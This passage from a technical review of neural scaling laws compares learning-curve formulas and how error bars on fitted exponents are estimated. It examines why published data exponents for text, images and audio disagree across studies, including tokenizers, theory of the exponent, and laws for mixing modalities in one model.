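| M4 | (L − E)/(I − L)^c = B/D^β | The loss starts at the guessing level I and ends at E |
| Piecewise power law | log L is quadratic in log D up to a switching size, then a straight line | The curve bends only at small sizes |
| Broken power law | L = E + (B/D^β)(1 + (D/d)^(1/f))^(−cf) | The slope changes near D = d |
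| Exponential | L = E + a·exp(−bD) | Some easy problems have no long tail of rare cases |
| Logarithmic | L = c − a·log D | Each doubling of the data removes the same amount of loss |

When the model is guessing, L is close to I, so the denominator on the left side of the M4 formula is close to zero and the left side is very large, matching B/D^β at small D. Once L is well below I, the denominator changes little and the formula behaves like an ordinary power law with a floor. Villalobos recommends M4 or the broken power law for the transitions at either end of the curve.

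In the broken power law, the slope of the reducible loss is −β well below the size d and −(β + c) well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each break adds three constants. With one break the formula has six, so a curve of six or seven points provides almost no test of it.

A logarithmic curve falls without limit, so it must eventually fail as a model of loss. In the three-point example, the best-fitting logarithmic curve drops by 0.135 with each tenfold increase in data and predicts a negative loss beyond about 620,000 examples.

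The exponential is a more serious alternative, since L = 0.130 + 0.316·exp(−D/6,320) passes through all three points of the example, just as the power law with a floor does. So does a shifted power law with no floor, L = B/(D − 866)^0.17. The shifted power law is implausible because its loss is infinite at 866 examples, but there are no measurements below 1,000 to rule it out. The three points therefore don't determine the exponent, or even whether the loss follows a power law. At a million examples, the power law with a floor (exponent 0.50) predicts a loss of 0.109, the shifted power law (exponent 0.17) predicts 0.088, and the exponential predicts 0.130.

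### What comparisons of formulas have found

Viering and Loog review studies that fitted several formulas to the same curves. Most of these studies favour the power law, usually with a floor. Frey and Fisher found that a power law without a floor fitted decision trees best on 12 of 14 data sets, and Gu and colleagues later found that the version with a floor extrapolated best on larger data sets. Kolachina and colleagues found the same for machine translation in 30 settings.

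Other studies disagree. One fitted decision-tree curves on 121 data sets and found that at least one formula fit well on 86 of them. The exponential had the lowest error on 64 data sets and the power law with a floor on 13. The study measured error only on the points used for fitting, so it does not show which formula would have best predicted results for larger training sets. Another study trained neural networks on artificial problems and found exponential curves when the inputs were binary and power laws when they were real numbers, though the difference was not always clear.

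In theory, error can fall exponentially or as a power law as the training set grows. Viering and Loog give the example of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. If the two classes are far apart and equally common, it makes a mistake only when all n training examples belong to the other class, which happens with probability 2^(−n). When the classes overlap, the error can fall as a power law.

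In the most extensive comparison they cover, power laws often fitted well but were not clearly better than other formulas. Two formulas with four constants did better when there were enough points. One of them, known as MMF, can be rewritten as

L = E + (I − E)·b/(b + D^β)

This formula has a guessing level, a floor and an exponent, and it reduces to a power law at large D. Its advantage may come from describing the start of the curve better, since its tail has the same form.

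The case for the piecewise law comes from small data sets. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, took image models already trained on a large general collection and continued training them on a few labelled images. For most classification tasks they fitted the curve to subsets of one to five images per class and predicted the accuracy on much larger subsets. Their formula for the error has a quadratic part and a straight part that join smoothly, with four constants in all. Many choices of the data size where the two parts join fit the small subsets about equally well, so they predicted that size with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the curves of other data sets. They fitted the other three constants by least squares on the logarithms.

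Compared with the power law, this improved predictions by an average of 37 percent across 16 classification data sets and 33 percent across 10 object-detection data sets. It did better on 12 of the 16 classification sets. The average prediction error fell from 10.3 to 2.0 percentage points on Caltech256, a general photograph collection, but rose from 2.6 to 4.0 on a set of bird species. The improvement depends on having many earlier curves to learn from. The group also found that, in this setting, fits without the floor usually predicted as well as fits with it, or better, probably because the runs were too far from any floor to measure it.

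The largest test of the plain power law with a floor is Ding's (2026) *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*. Following the same protocol, 127 graduate students each trained models from up to six families on 3 of 18 tabular data sets, such as customer records and house prices. They used seven nested subsets of each training set, from 1 to 100 percent of the data. The 11,536 runs gave 1,648 fitted curves. Ding limited the exponent to between 0 and 3 and, for classification, the floor to between 0 and 1.

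Of all the fits, 77.7 percent had an R² above 0.8. The share was about 88 to 95 percent for tree-based models, support vector machines and ordinary linear models, but 47.5 percent for ridge regression and 23.8 percent for lasso, which are linear models that penalize large coefficients. With little data, the lasso penalty pushed every coefficient to zero, so the model always predicted the average and its error stayed flat. Ridge regression on Californian house prices got worse for a while as data was added, which no power law of this form can fit. Ding kept the penalties fixed at every dataset size. Retuning them might have removed some of these failures, so they are only partly evidence against the formula.

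The fitted exponent also depends on the floor. Ding lists 26 classification fits with a floor below 0.15, and in seven of them the fitted floor is zero. Six of those seven have exponents below 0.22, while all 19 fits with a positive floor have higher exponents. One of the seven, a linear model of credit risk whose data set has 1,000 rows, has an exponent of 0.038 and would need 2.8 billion examples to reach the target error of 0.15. A fitted floor exactly at its limit suggests that the data did not determine it.

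### Why a high R² does not establish a power law

R² measures the curve's errors relative to the total variation in the losses. Losses on a learning curve vary a lot because they fall, so almost any falling curve has a high R². In the three-point example, the straight line with no floor has an R² of 0.975 on the logarithms, despite errors of up to 11 percent. The logarithmic curve, which predicts an impossible negative loss, has an R² of 0.92 on the losses themselves. The power law with a floor and the exponential both have an R² of 1.

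Adding constants to a formula raises R² whether or not the formula is right, and fitting three constants to a seven-point curve leaves only four degrees of freedom to test it. A high R² can also be weak evidence for the exponent. In the fits by Ferbach's group, one exponent came with an R² of 0.997, yet a slightly better fit replaced it with two quite different ones.

The pattern of the misses is more informative than their size. If the misses are random, positive and negative ones should be mixed along the curve. If the curve is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, like the straight line in the example, the formula has the wrong shape, even if the misses are small.

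It also helps to fit at least one rival formula and hold some points out of the fit, as Viering and Loog recommend. They want researchers to report the quality of each fit as well as its constants. By this standard, the evidence for deep networks was weak when they wrote, because the 2017 Baidu study and its best-known successors had tested no rival formulas.

### Error bars on the exponent

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of β by simulating repeats of the experiment. Besiroglu's group drew 240 runs at random, with replacement, from their original 240 and refitted the law, repeating this 4,000 times. The standard deviation of the 4,000 values of β, which serves as its standard error, was 0.02. For B, estimated at 2,085, it was 1,293. B is much less certain because a slightly higher β can offset a much higher B.

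A bootstrap confidence interval is reliable only if the fitting procedure it repeats is reliable. Hoffmann's group reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent at which the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would need about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500. The cause was again early stopping, which left each refit so close to its starting point that all the refits gave nearly the same exponent.

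Drawing runs with replacement doesn't work on a curve with very few points, because most draws leave out at least one size. With three points, 21 of the 27 possible draws do. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) used a wild bootstrap, which keeps every size. Each repeat gives the residuals (the differences between the measured losses and the fitted curve) random signs, adds them back to the curve and refits it. The 95 percent interval comes from 4,000 repeats, with a correction for bias and skew.

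A wild bootstrap also assumes that the formula is correct. For the straight-line fit to the logarithms in the example, it gives exponents of 0.22, 0.24 or 0.27, depending on the signs given to the residuals. This interval excludes 0.50, the exponent that the same points give when the formula includes a floor. With the floor included, the curve passes through every point, so there are no residuals to flip and the interval has zero width. Neither interval is a useful measure of the uncertainty.

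Jain and colleagues calculate the uncertainty from a matrix of how much each predicted value changes with each constant. They leave out the variance of the scatter around the fit, which the standard formula multiplies by, so the width of their error bars on the logarithmic scale depends on which sizes they measured and not on how noisy the measurements were.

Repeating the subsets, as Partin's group did with its 20 shuffles, takes more compute than bootstrapping one set of runs but is more direct. Researchers can fit a separate curve to each repeat and measure the spread of the exponents. In the example, two repeats whose middle losses differed from the original by 5 percent in opposite directions would give exponents of 0.42 and 0.59. This spread includes the variation caused by drawing different examples, which can only be inferred from a bootstrap on one set of runs. The spread can still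 understate the uncertainty when the repeats share training or test examples, because their errors are then not independent.

It also leaves out differences between research groups, which Ding's benchmark can measure. All the students used the same seed and data split, so they would have gotten identical exponents if they had implemented the protocol identically. The exponents were identical for 13 of the 71 combinations of data set and model with at least five students. Across all 71, the standard deviation of the exponent averaged 14.4 percent of its mean. The differences came from steps the protocol left open, such as how to encode categories and fill in missing values. In ten combinations the spread was 30 percent or more, which Ding attributes mostly to programming mistakes.

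The 14 percent spread comes from students rather than research teams, working with small data sets of at most 54,000 rows, so it may not carry over to large neural networks. It also excludes variation between seeds, which would increase it. Ding advises any single group to make its error bars wide enough to cover the 14 percent, and to require a gap of at least 15 percent before saying that one model's exponent is higher than another's. This threshold is low, because 14 percent is only one standard deviation.

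## Exponents measured for text, images and audio, and why studies disagree

Published exponents for images differ by a factor of four, far more than the 14 percent spread in Ding's benchmark, and studies disagree about whether the exponent is larger for images than for text. Two studies allow the best comparison because each used a single set-up to fit L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to text, images and audio.

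### The published values

The 2023 rows in the table come from Aghajanyan and colleagues. They trained models of seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on three amounts of each kind of data, so 21 runs determine the five constants in each fit. They treat code and molecules as modalities of their own. By their test, two kinds of data are different modalities if a model of the first has more than three times its usual perplexity on the second. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy.)

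The 2026 rows come from Khandelwal and colleagues, whose models have 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They fitted text, images and audio jointly, including runs on mixed data, so each value depends slightly on how they modelled mixing. The last column shows the result of applying the halving rule to the data term, B/D^β.

| Year | Data | Tokenizer | Training tokens (billions) | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the data term |
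|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Text | Word pieces, vocabulary of 65,536 | 5, 10, 100 | 0.22 | 23 times |
| 2023 | Code | Same as text | 5, 10, 100 | 0.32 | 9 times |
| 2023 | Molecules, written as strings | Same as text | 5, 10, 100 | 0.26 | 14 times |
| 2023 | Images | 1,024 tokens per image, 8,192 codes | 5, 10, 100 | 0.13 | 207 times |
| 2023 | Images with captions | Image codes and word pieces | 5, 10, 100 | 0.11 | 545 times |
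| 2023 | Speech | 50 tokens per second, 2,000 codes | 5, 10, 100 | 0.24 | 18 times |
| 2023 | Speech with transcripts | Speech codes and word pieces | 5, 10, 100 | 0.24 | 18 times |
| 2026 | Text | Word pieces, vocabulary of about 131,000 | 10 to 100 | 0.34 | 8 times |
| 2026 | Images with captions | About 131,000 image codes, and word pieces | 5 to 25 | 0.51 | 3.9 times |
| 2026 | Audio, half of it paired with text | 40 tokens per second, about 4,000 codes, and word pieces | 5 to 25 | 0.52 | 3.8 times |

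Images had a much smaller exponent than text in the 2023 study but a larger one in the 2026 study. Halving the data term for images takes 207 times as much data by the 2023 fit and 3.9 times as much by the 2026 fit. The disagreement is larger than these figures suggest, because the 2026 "vision" data are pictures with captions, and the closest match in the 2023 study has an exponent of 0.11, which is smaller than that study's exponent for images. The studies agree more on audio, which has a larger exponent than text in both, though by very different margins.

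The 2023 study also found no evidence that joining two modalities makes a curve steeper. Images with captions have a slightly smaller exponent than images alone, and speech with transcripts has the same exponent as speech alone. The image result is weak evidence, because about 89 percent of the tokens in the joint data (614 billion of 690 billion) are image tokens. The joint exponent would stay close to the image exponent even if the captions were learned much faster.

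Text has the most measurements, and they agree more closely. Besides the 0.22 and 0.34 in the table, Hoffmann's group reported 0.28, and Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.37 when they refitted the same runs.

Khandelwal and colleagues also list a vision exponent of 0.34 for dense models, but its source doesn't support calling it a vision exponent. The value comes from *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), in which Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained models of about 0.3 to 4 billion parameters on captioned images, documents with images in them, and plain text. These models take in images and text but produce only text. Each image enters as a grid of patches, with no tokenizer, so there are no image tokens to predict. The exponent was 0.335 for the loss averaged over the three kinds of data. Fitted separately, it was 0.339 for captioned images, 0.338 for the documents and 0.338 for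 plain text. It is therefore another text exponent, for text that sometimes comes with an image, and doesn't measure how fast a model learns to predict images.

### Causes that experiments have checked

Several studies changed one factor and refitted the power law. The first three rows of the table come from Aghajanyan and colleagues, and the rest from Shukor and colleagues.

| What changed | Exponent before | Exponent after |
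|---|---|---|
| Training objective, on speech | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Training objective, on text | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Text replaced by code | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Separate image encoder added | 0.335 | 0.338 |
| Proportions of captions, documents and text | 0.335 | 0.338 to 0.354 |
| Dense models replaced by sparse ones | 0.335 | 0.372 |

The 2023 group normally trained its models to fill in hidden stretches of the data as well as to continue it. When it switched to ordinary next-token prediction, the exponents barely changed. Because this required training new models, it also shows that the fitted exponents for speech and text are repeatable to within about 0.01.

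Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, contain many alternative blocks and use only a few of them for each token. Khandelwal's group used sparse models throughout, whereas the 2023 models were dense. The group's 8.3-billion-parameter model activates only 2.6 billion parameters at a time. Going from dense to sparse raised the exponent by 0.037 in Shukor's tests, about a tenth of the gap between the two image exponents. But those tests measured text prediction, and sparsity might matter more for image tokens.

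The exponents changed most with the data. Code and text went through the same tokenizer and the same models, and their exponents still differ by 0.10. Differences between two image collections could therefore account for part of the disagreement. The 2023 group took its images from large web collections and removed explicit and watermarked pictures. Khandelwal and colleagues used a curated set of captioned images and suggest that cleaner data may have shifted their exponents. Neither group refitted its law on the same data with more or less filtering.

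Unstable fitting explains little of the reversal. Khandelwal's group refitted its law after leaving out one model size at a time, after dropping a random tenth of the runs, and with only the smaller models. The text exponent ranged from 0.31 to 0.40 and the vision exponent from 0.51 to 0.83, taking averages for the first two kinds of refit. The vision exponent was higher than the text exponent every time, and no fit came near 0.13. The audio exponent is much less certain, ranging from 0.46 to 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.17 across the random refits.

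Audio studies disagree about α as well as β. When a developer's computing budget grows, the ratio β/α determines how to split the increase between a larger model and more data. In Khandelwal's fit, the model should grow as the budget to the power 0.62 and the data as the budget to the power 0.38. SODA, a 2026 study of dense audio models, found roughly the opposite, with 0.37 for the model and 0.58 for the data. The 2023 speech constants also favour data. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse models and cleaner recordings, which is plausible, but they ran no dense models to check.

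### Tokenizers and what the loss counts

The number of tokens per image or per second of audio changes only B, but it determines which part of the learning curve a study covers. In the 2023 study, five billion tokens correspond to about 4.9 million images or about 28,000 hours of speech. Two studies with the same token counts can therefore cover different parts of the curve, and they can measure different exponents if its slope changes.

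Information lost in tokenization is harder to rule out as a reason why studies disagree. Aghajanyan and colleagues compared several image tokenizers by converting photographs into tokens and back, then measuring how accurately an existing classifier identified the objects. Accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points with the tokenizer they chose and by 12.4 points with a coarser one that used 256 tokens per image and 1,024 codes. They chose the tokenizer on such measures of quality and fitted the scaling law with that one only, so they didn't measure how the choice of tokenizer affects β.

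Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, prove that a reversible re-encoding of the input leaves the exponent and the floor unchanged. Because the scrambling can be undone, every predictor for the original inputs has a counterpart with the same error on the scrambled ones, so the best possible error and the number of examples needed to approach it stay the same. The proof assumes a learner that can do the unscrambling, which may be hard for a real network. In their experiments, however, language models, image classifiers and speech recognisers had nearly the same curves before and after reversible scrambling.

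By contrast, a lossy encoding that merged many codes into a few raised the floor and flattened the curve. In another test, the group added noise to patients' vital signs, which models used to predict deaths in hospital. When the share of the relevant information that survived fell from 75 to 25 percent, the fitted exponent dropped from 0.284 to 0.193 and the floor rose from 2.65 to 5.14.

In Han's formula, lost information changes the prefactor and the floor but not β. If that is right, the lower exponents come from fitting a limited range of a curve whose floor has risen. Otherwise, lossy encoding does slow learning. Either way, a coarse tokenizer could give images a small fitted exponent.

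Still, these results don't carry over directly to models that generate images. The proof concerns inputs whose correct answers, such as category labels, stay the same when the tokenizer changes. A generative model has to predict the tokens themselves, so a new tokenizer changes the answers. Predicting one of 8,192 image codes is a different task from predicting one of 131,000, even for the same photograph. Han and colleagues say that losses in different modalities are probably not comparable, which is one reason they don't use their formula to predict image scaling from text.

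The 2026 vision loss also includes the caption tokens, which follow the image in half of the examples and precede it in the other half. If image and caption tokens have different exponents, the combined loss is not a power law, and the fitted β is a compromise that depends on the share of each. Khandelwal and colleagues refit some constants separately for captions and images, and found that text data improved the model's prediction of captions but worsened its prediction of images. They did not refit β separately, and there is no 2026 exponent for image tokens alone.

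### An error measure that may not be the loss

The constants published in 2023 also give implausibly high losses. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the values of A, B, E, α and β give a loss of about 18 for text and 53 for images. Guessing evenly among all 65,536 vocabulary entries would give only 11.1.

Aghajanyan and colleagues describe L as the loss throughout, but they probably fitted perplexity. The numbers make sense as perplexities, since a perplexity of 18 on text corresponds to a cross-entropy of 2.9, which is reasonable for a model of this size. When they later test their law on a larger model, they also use a ratio of perplexities where their formula has a ratio of losses.

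If so, the exponents in the two halves of the table measure different things. Converting the 2023 values for the largest model back into cross-entropies at 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens, and fitting a power law with a floor to them, gives exponents of about 0.11 for text and 0.04 for images. Images still have a smaller exponent than text, so the studies still rank the two in opposite orders, and the gap between their exponents widens. The new exponents are rough because the conversion relies on published constants rounded to two decimal places and on a curve the group had already fitted.

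The two groups also set learning rates differently. The 2023 study chose a rate for each model size and used it for every modality and every amount of data, reducing it only when a run stalled. Khandelwal's group raised the rate with the amount of data. For its smallest model, the rate at 100 billion tokens was 2.5 times the rate at 5 billion. Without a search for the best rate at each data size, it is impossible to tell whether the fixed rate made the 2023 curves steeper or shallower.

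The tokenizer and the words in the vision loss seem the most likely main causes of the reversal, because the experiments on objectives, sparsity and mixtures changed β too little to explain it. No published experiment has isolated either cause. A direct test would train the same models on the same pictures, once with each tokenizer, and measure the cross-entropy on image tokens only.

### What theory says sets the exponent

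Theorists have proposed several explanations of the exponent, which make it depend on different properties of the data or the network. The first is the frequency of rare cases, as in the model by Novikov in which a learner can handle only situations it has already met. Suppose the k-th most common situation has a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+τ), where a smaller τ means a heavier tail of rare cases. After D examples, the learner has met most situations with a probability above 1/D, which are roughly the first D^(1/(1+τ)). The total probability of the rest shrinks as that number to the power −τ. The error therefore falls as a power law with exponent

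β = τ/(1+τ)

This gives an exponent of 0.5 for τ = 1 and 0.33 for τ = 0.5. The 2023 image exponent of 0.13 requires a τ of about 0.15, an extremely heavy tail, while the 2026 value of 0.51 requires a τ of about 1.04.

The second explanation is the dimension of the data. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of these ways is the dimension, d, of the data manifold. If D examples are spread over d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to D^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to the fourth power of this distance, the exponent is 4/d, a formula that Novikov cites from earlier work. With more dimensions, the error falls more slowly as examples are added, because halving the distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many examples.

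By this formula, an exponent of 0.13 implies about 31 dimensions and 0.51 implies about 8. Two large collections of web photographs are unlikely to differ that much in dimension. If the formula applies to these models at all, at least one of the exponents must reflect something other than the pictures, such as the tokens that represent them.

The third explanation is that, near the end of training, a network's error is approximately a sum of independent components, each shrinking exponentially at its own rate. These rates are the spectrum of the task. The fast components disappear first, so the total error falls more and more slowly. If the i-th rate is proportional to 1/i^(1+τ), and each component's share of the initial error is proportional to its rate, the total error again follows a power law, with exponent τ/(1+τ). Novikov derives this for the number of training steps, and other theorists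 apply the same idea to the amount of data. The spectrum depends on the network as well as the data, so two network designs could have different exponents on the same images.

### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

These explanations all contain a quantity that is hard to measure in real data, such as τ or d. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the exponent from two measurable properties of a text.

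The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of the preceding tokens. They find that the remaining uncertainty after n tokens falls roughly as n^(−h). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. They count how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart, compare this with the frequency expected by chance, and find that the strongest link falls as n^(−c).

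A model can use a link only if the training data contain enough examples to distinguish it from chance. Random variation in the counts shrinks as D^(−1/2), so the most distant usable link satisfies n^(−c) = D^(−1/2), which gives n = D^(1/(2c)). Putting this distance into the first relation gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−h/(2c)), so the exponent is

β = h/(2c)

In this theory, more data helps mainly by increasing how far back the model can use context. The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance.

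| Text collection | h | c | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The group then trained small language models of two designs on different amounts of each collection. The 95 percent interval for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and to all 8 points on WikiText. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data. When the group rescaled those curves by the amounts the theory gives, they fell onto nearly one line, which is a stricter test than matching a single slope.

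The prediction has no constants fitted to the learning curve, but it does depend partly on trained models. Almost all long contexts are unique, so counting can't determine the uncertainty that remains for them. The group instead estimated h from the losses of its best-trained models. Several designs, including one that works from counts, gave consistent values, so h is less likely to reflect a quirk of one network.

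The predicted exponents are below most of those in the first table, partly because the group compares them with the slope of the whole loss, without subtracting a floor. The tests also cover a small range, since even with the most data the usable context was only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText the links between tokens weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the exponent will change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts.

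Cagnetta and colleagues measured only text. The same two statistics can be measured for image and audio tokens, and doing so for two tokenizers would take much less compute than a full set of training runs. If h/(2c) differed greatly between the 2023 and 2026 image tokens, that would be good evidence that the tokenizer caused the reversal. The method would need some adaptation for images, because tokens that are far apart in the sequence can be neighbours in the two-dimensional picture.

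### Why an exponent does not identify its cause

The rare-case and spectral explanations lead to the same formula, τ/(1+τ), but τ describes situations in the world in the first and the learning rates of a network's components in the second. Novikov adds a third explanation. If many learners or components improve exponentially, at rates that follow a gamma distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), their average follows a power law. Because different mechanisms can produce the same shape, he argues that a curve does not reveal how the learner works.

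A power law in the loss doesn't require one in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power laws in the loss of models trained on random walks through networks of points, and Cagnetta and colleagues point out that these data have no explicit power-law structure.

Novikov also claims that the shape of a curve depends mainly on the data and only secondarily on the learner. This fits the Baidu study, where different word-prediction designs had nearly the same exponent, and it fits the difference between text and code. But he also argues that a network's spectrum can produce a curve as easily as rare cases can. This weakens his claim, because we can't tell from the curve which of them produced it. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the design to matter in some cases, with shallow networks having much smaller exponents on language than the models they tested. In a simplified, artificial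 language, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter at every position) needed less data than transformers, the design behind today's language models.

An image exponent of 0.51 might therefore come from a light tail of rare pictures, a low-dimensional data set, a tokenizer that produces predictable codes, or captions that the model learns quickly. The forecast depends on the cause. If the captions made the curve steep, it should flatten once the model has learned them and the remaining error is in the image tokens. If the exponent comes from the pictures themselves, the curve could stay steep up to much larger data sets.

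## Models trained on several modalities at once: how mixing enters the fitted law

The exponents compared so far describe how fast a model learns one kind of data. A model trained on text, images and sound together uses the same parameters for all of them, so learning one kind may slow or speed up learning the others. Researchers have included this interaction in the learning-curve formula in two ways. Aghajanyan and colleagues add terms to the average of two unimodal curves, while Khandelwal and colleagues keep the unimodal formula but change the data amount and model size entered into it. The choice determines whether a fit can show that mixing makes a curve steeper, or only that it moves the curve up or down.

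### An interaction added to the average of two curves

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models on seven pairs of data sets, such as speech with text and text with code, and drew half of the tokens from each. They fitted the loss of the joint model with

L = ½(L₁ + L₂) − S + a/N^p + b/D^q

L₁ and L₂ are the losses that the two unimodal laws predict for models of size N, each trained on one of the data sets, and D is the total number of tokens. The average of L₁ and L₂ is the expected loss if the two kinds of data neither help nor hinder each other. The synergy constant S is the largest reduction in loss that information shared by the two data sets can bring. The last two terms measure competition. The term a/N^p is the loss added by fitting both kinds of data into a limited model, and b/D^q is the loss added by learning both from limited data. The first shrinks with exponent p as the model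 grows, and the second with exponent q as the data grows.

Joint training beats separate training when

S > a/N^p + b/D^q

The baseline is two separate models of size N, each trained on as many tokens of its own modality as the joint model gets. The joint model uses the same training compute as the pair but has half as many parameters in total. Suppose S is 0.30 and the competition terms are 0.25 and 0.15. The joint model's loss is then 0.10 above the average of the separate models. If a larger run cuts the two terms to 0.15 and 0.10, the joint model's loss is 0.05 below that average. Over that range the joint curve falls faster than the average of the two separate curves, so under this law mixing can steepen a curve, at least for a while.

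To find the least compute at which synergy begins, the group minimised the training compute, 6ND, along the line where S equals the competition. At the minimum, the size term times p equals the data term times q. For speech and text, the fitted constants put the minimum at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens, or about 7.7 × 10^21 operations, which is only 1.6 tokens per parameter. A model of that size would get about 570 billion tokens under the ratio that Hoffmann's group recommended, so training at the minimum reaches synergy with the least compute but isn't a sensible way to reach a low loss.

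The group then tested the prediction with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, training each size on speech alone, text alone, or both. With 50 billion tokens, the 30-billion-parameter joint model beat the average of the speech-only and text-only models, as predicted. It was 4.5 times larger than any model in the fit, so the result tests the law outside its fitted range. But the test covers only one pair out of seven, and the group trained nothing between 6.7 and 30 billion parameters, so it cannot show how accurately the law located the crossing. It also checks the sign of an interaction and provides little evidence about exponents.

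In the same experiments, the average perplexity over both modalities fell smoothly, but the perplexity of a single modality sometimes stopped improving for long stretches while the other kept improving. In one speech-text run with 2.7 billion parameters, speech perplexity did not improve for about 15,000 steps, or about 15 billion tokens at the group's batch size. Such plateaus can distort learning curves taken from a joint run. If a measurement at 5 or 10 billion tokens falls inside one, the speech curve looks too flat before that point and too steep after it. Larger models had fewer plateaus.

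### Other modalities as a change in effective data and effective size

The 2023 law gives one loss for the whole mixture and says nothing about which modality pays. Khandelwal and colleagues instead wrote a law for each modality, fitted to experiments with text, vision and audio in many proportions. They ran 268 experiments in all, with up to 150 billion tokens each. Leaving repeated data aside, the law for one modality is

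L = E + A/[N·e^(c(1 − h))]^α + B/[D·e^g]^β

D counts only the target modality's tokens, and h is their share of all the training tokens. The coefficient c measures how much model capacity the target loses to the other modalities. To get g, each other modality's share of the tokens is multiplied by a transfer coefficient, v, and the products are added up. A negative v means the other modality interferes, as if some of the target's own tokens had been removed, and a positive v means it helps. Transfer has a direction, so vision can affect audio more than audio affects vision.

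The group chose the exponential because it keeps the effective amount of data positive. If each vision token instead cancelled half a text token, a mixture with three times as much vision as text would have a negative effective amount of text, and the formula would no longer work.

The consequence for exponents follows from one line of algebra. Because a power of a product is the product of the powers,

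B/[D·e^g]^β = (B·e^(−βg))/D^β

In a mixture with fixed proportions, g is constant, so the other modalities multiply the prefactor by e^(−βg) and leave β unchanged. The model-size term changes in the same way, with A multiplied by e^(−αc(1 − h)).

The fitted coefficient from vision to text is −0.558, so when half of the training tokens are visual, g is −0.279 and the effective amount of text is e^(−0.279), or 76 percent, of the real amount. With β = 0.337, this multiplies the text data term by e^(0.337 × 0.279), an increase of about 10 percent. The model would need 1.32 times as many text tokens to make up for it. The capacity coefficient for text is −0.457, so the model also behaves as if it had 80 percent of its parameters. The table applies the same calculation to each pair of modalities in equal parts.

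| Modality measured | Other half of the tokens | Effective data | Change in the data term | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Vision | 76% | 10% larger | 80% |
| Text | Audio | 108% | 2% smaller | 80% |
| Vision | Text | 75% | 16% larger | 66% |
| Vision | Audio | 107% | 3% smaller | 66% |
| Audio | Text | 95% | 3% larger | 39% |
| Audio | Vision | 67% | 23% larger | 39% |

Sharing a model hurts audio most, mainly by reducing the capacity available to it. The two rows in which audio appears to help, audio to text and audio to vision, are the least reliable. When the group refitted the law to random subsets of the runs, these two coefficients varied by more than their own size, so the group treats both effects as zero.

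The coefficients for interference between text and vision kept their sign in every kind of refit, but the evidence for a separate data effect is weaker than it appears in the table. Removing all six transfer coefficients left the law's average error unchanged and raised its largest error from 2.16 to 2.61 percent, while removing the three capacity coefficients raised the average error by 38 percent. The transfer and capacity effects both grow with the share of the other modalities. They can be separated in the fit only because transfer acts on the data term and capacity on the model-size term, so some of what the law attributes to lost data may be lost capacity.

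The effects are also small compared with the whole loss. In one set of runs, the group kept text at 100 billion tokens and divided another 50 billion between vision and audio, with splits ranging from 45 billion vision and 5 billion audio to 25 billion each. The text loss hardly changed. The fitted coefficients are enough to explain this, since they predict that the text data term is only about 3 percent larger in the most visual mixture than in the even one, and that term is only part of the loss. The group instead took the result as a sign that the sparse models keep the modalities apart. Their routing analysis is evidence against this, since all modalities used the same expert blocks in nearly the same proportions.

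### Why this law cannot find a change of exponent

The law has a single β for each modality, which applies to both unimodal and mixed runs. If mixing steepened the text curve, the fitted β would fall between the true unimodal and mixed values, and the rest of the difference would show up in v and c. The group tested versions of the law without transfer, without capacity sharing, without repetition, and with a capacity coefficient for each pair of modalities, but none of them lets β differ between mixed and unimodal runs. The fitted β = 0.34 for text is therefore not evidence that mixing leaves the text exponent unchanged, because the law assumes that it does.

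The runs would also be a poor test of that assumption for text. The text-and-vision mixtures contain either 25 billion text tokens or between 75 and 95 billion, and the three-way mixtures always contain 100 billion. This fourfold range is too narrow to estimate a separate exponent with much confidence. A better design would keep the proportions constant, increase the total number of tokens a hundredfold across runs, and fit β to the mixed runs alone.

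Proportions that shift along the curve cause a different error. Suppose researchers hold the vision tokens constant and add only text. Each new text token adds data and also lowers the share of vision, which reduces the interference. Differentiating the data term gives a local exponent of

β(1 − v·h₁·h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the shares of text and vision. With equal shares and v = −0.558, the text curve has a local exponent of 0.38 instead of 0.34. Somebody comparing it with a text-only curve would conclude that the multimodal model learns text faster, when vision has only been getting out of the way.

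Repeated data distorts the curve in the opposite direction. For scarce modalities, the full law replaces D by the number of unique tokens multiplied by

1 + R(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))

where r is the number of passes over the data. The fitted R is 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio, so endless repetition of a vision data set is worth at most one extra pass over new data. The second pass over vision data is worth 63 percent as much as fresh data and the third 23 percent. If researchers count every pass as data, the vision exponent of 0.51 shrinks to a local value of 0.23 at two passes and 0.11 at three. A multimodal study that repeats its images but not its text will therefore find a flatter image curve for reasons unrelated to images.

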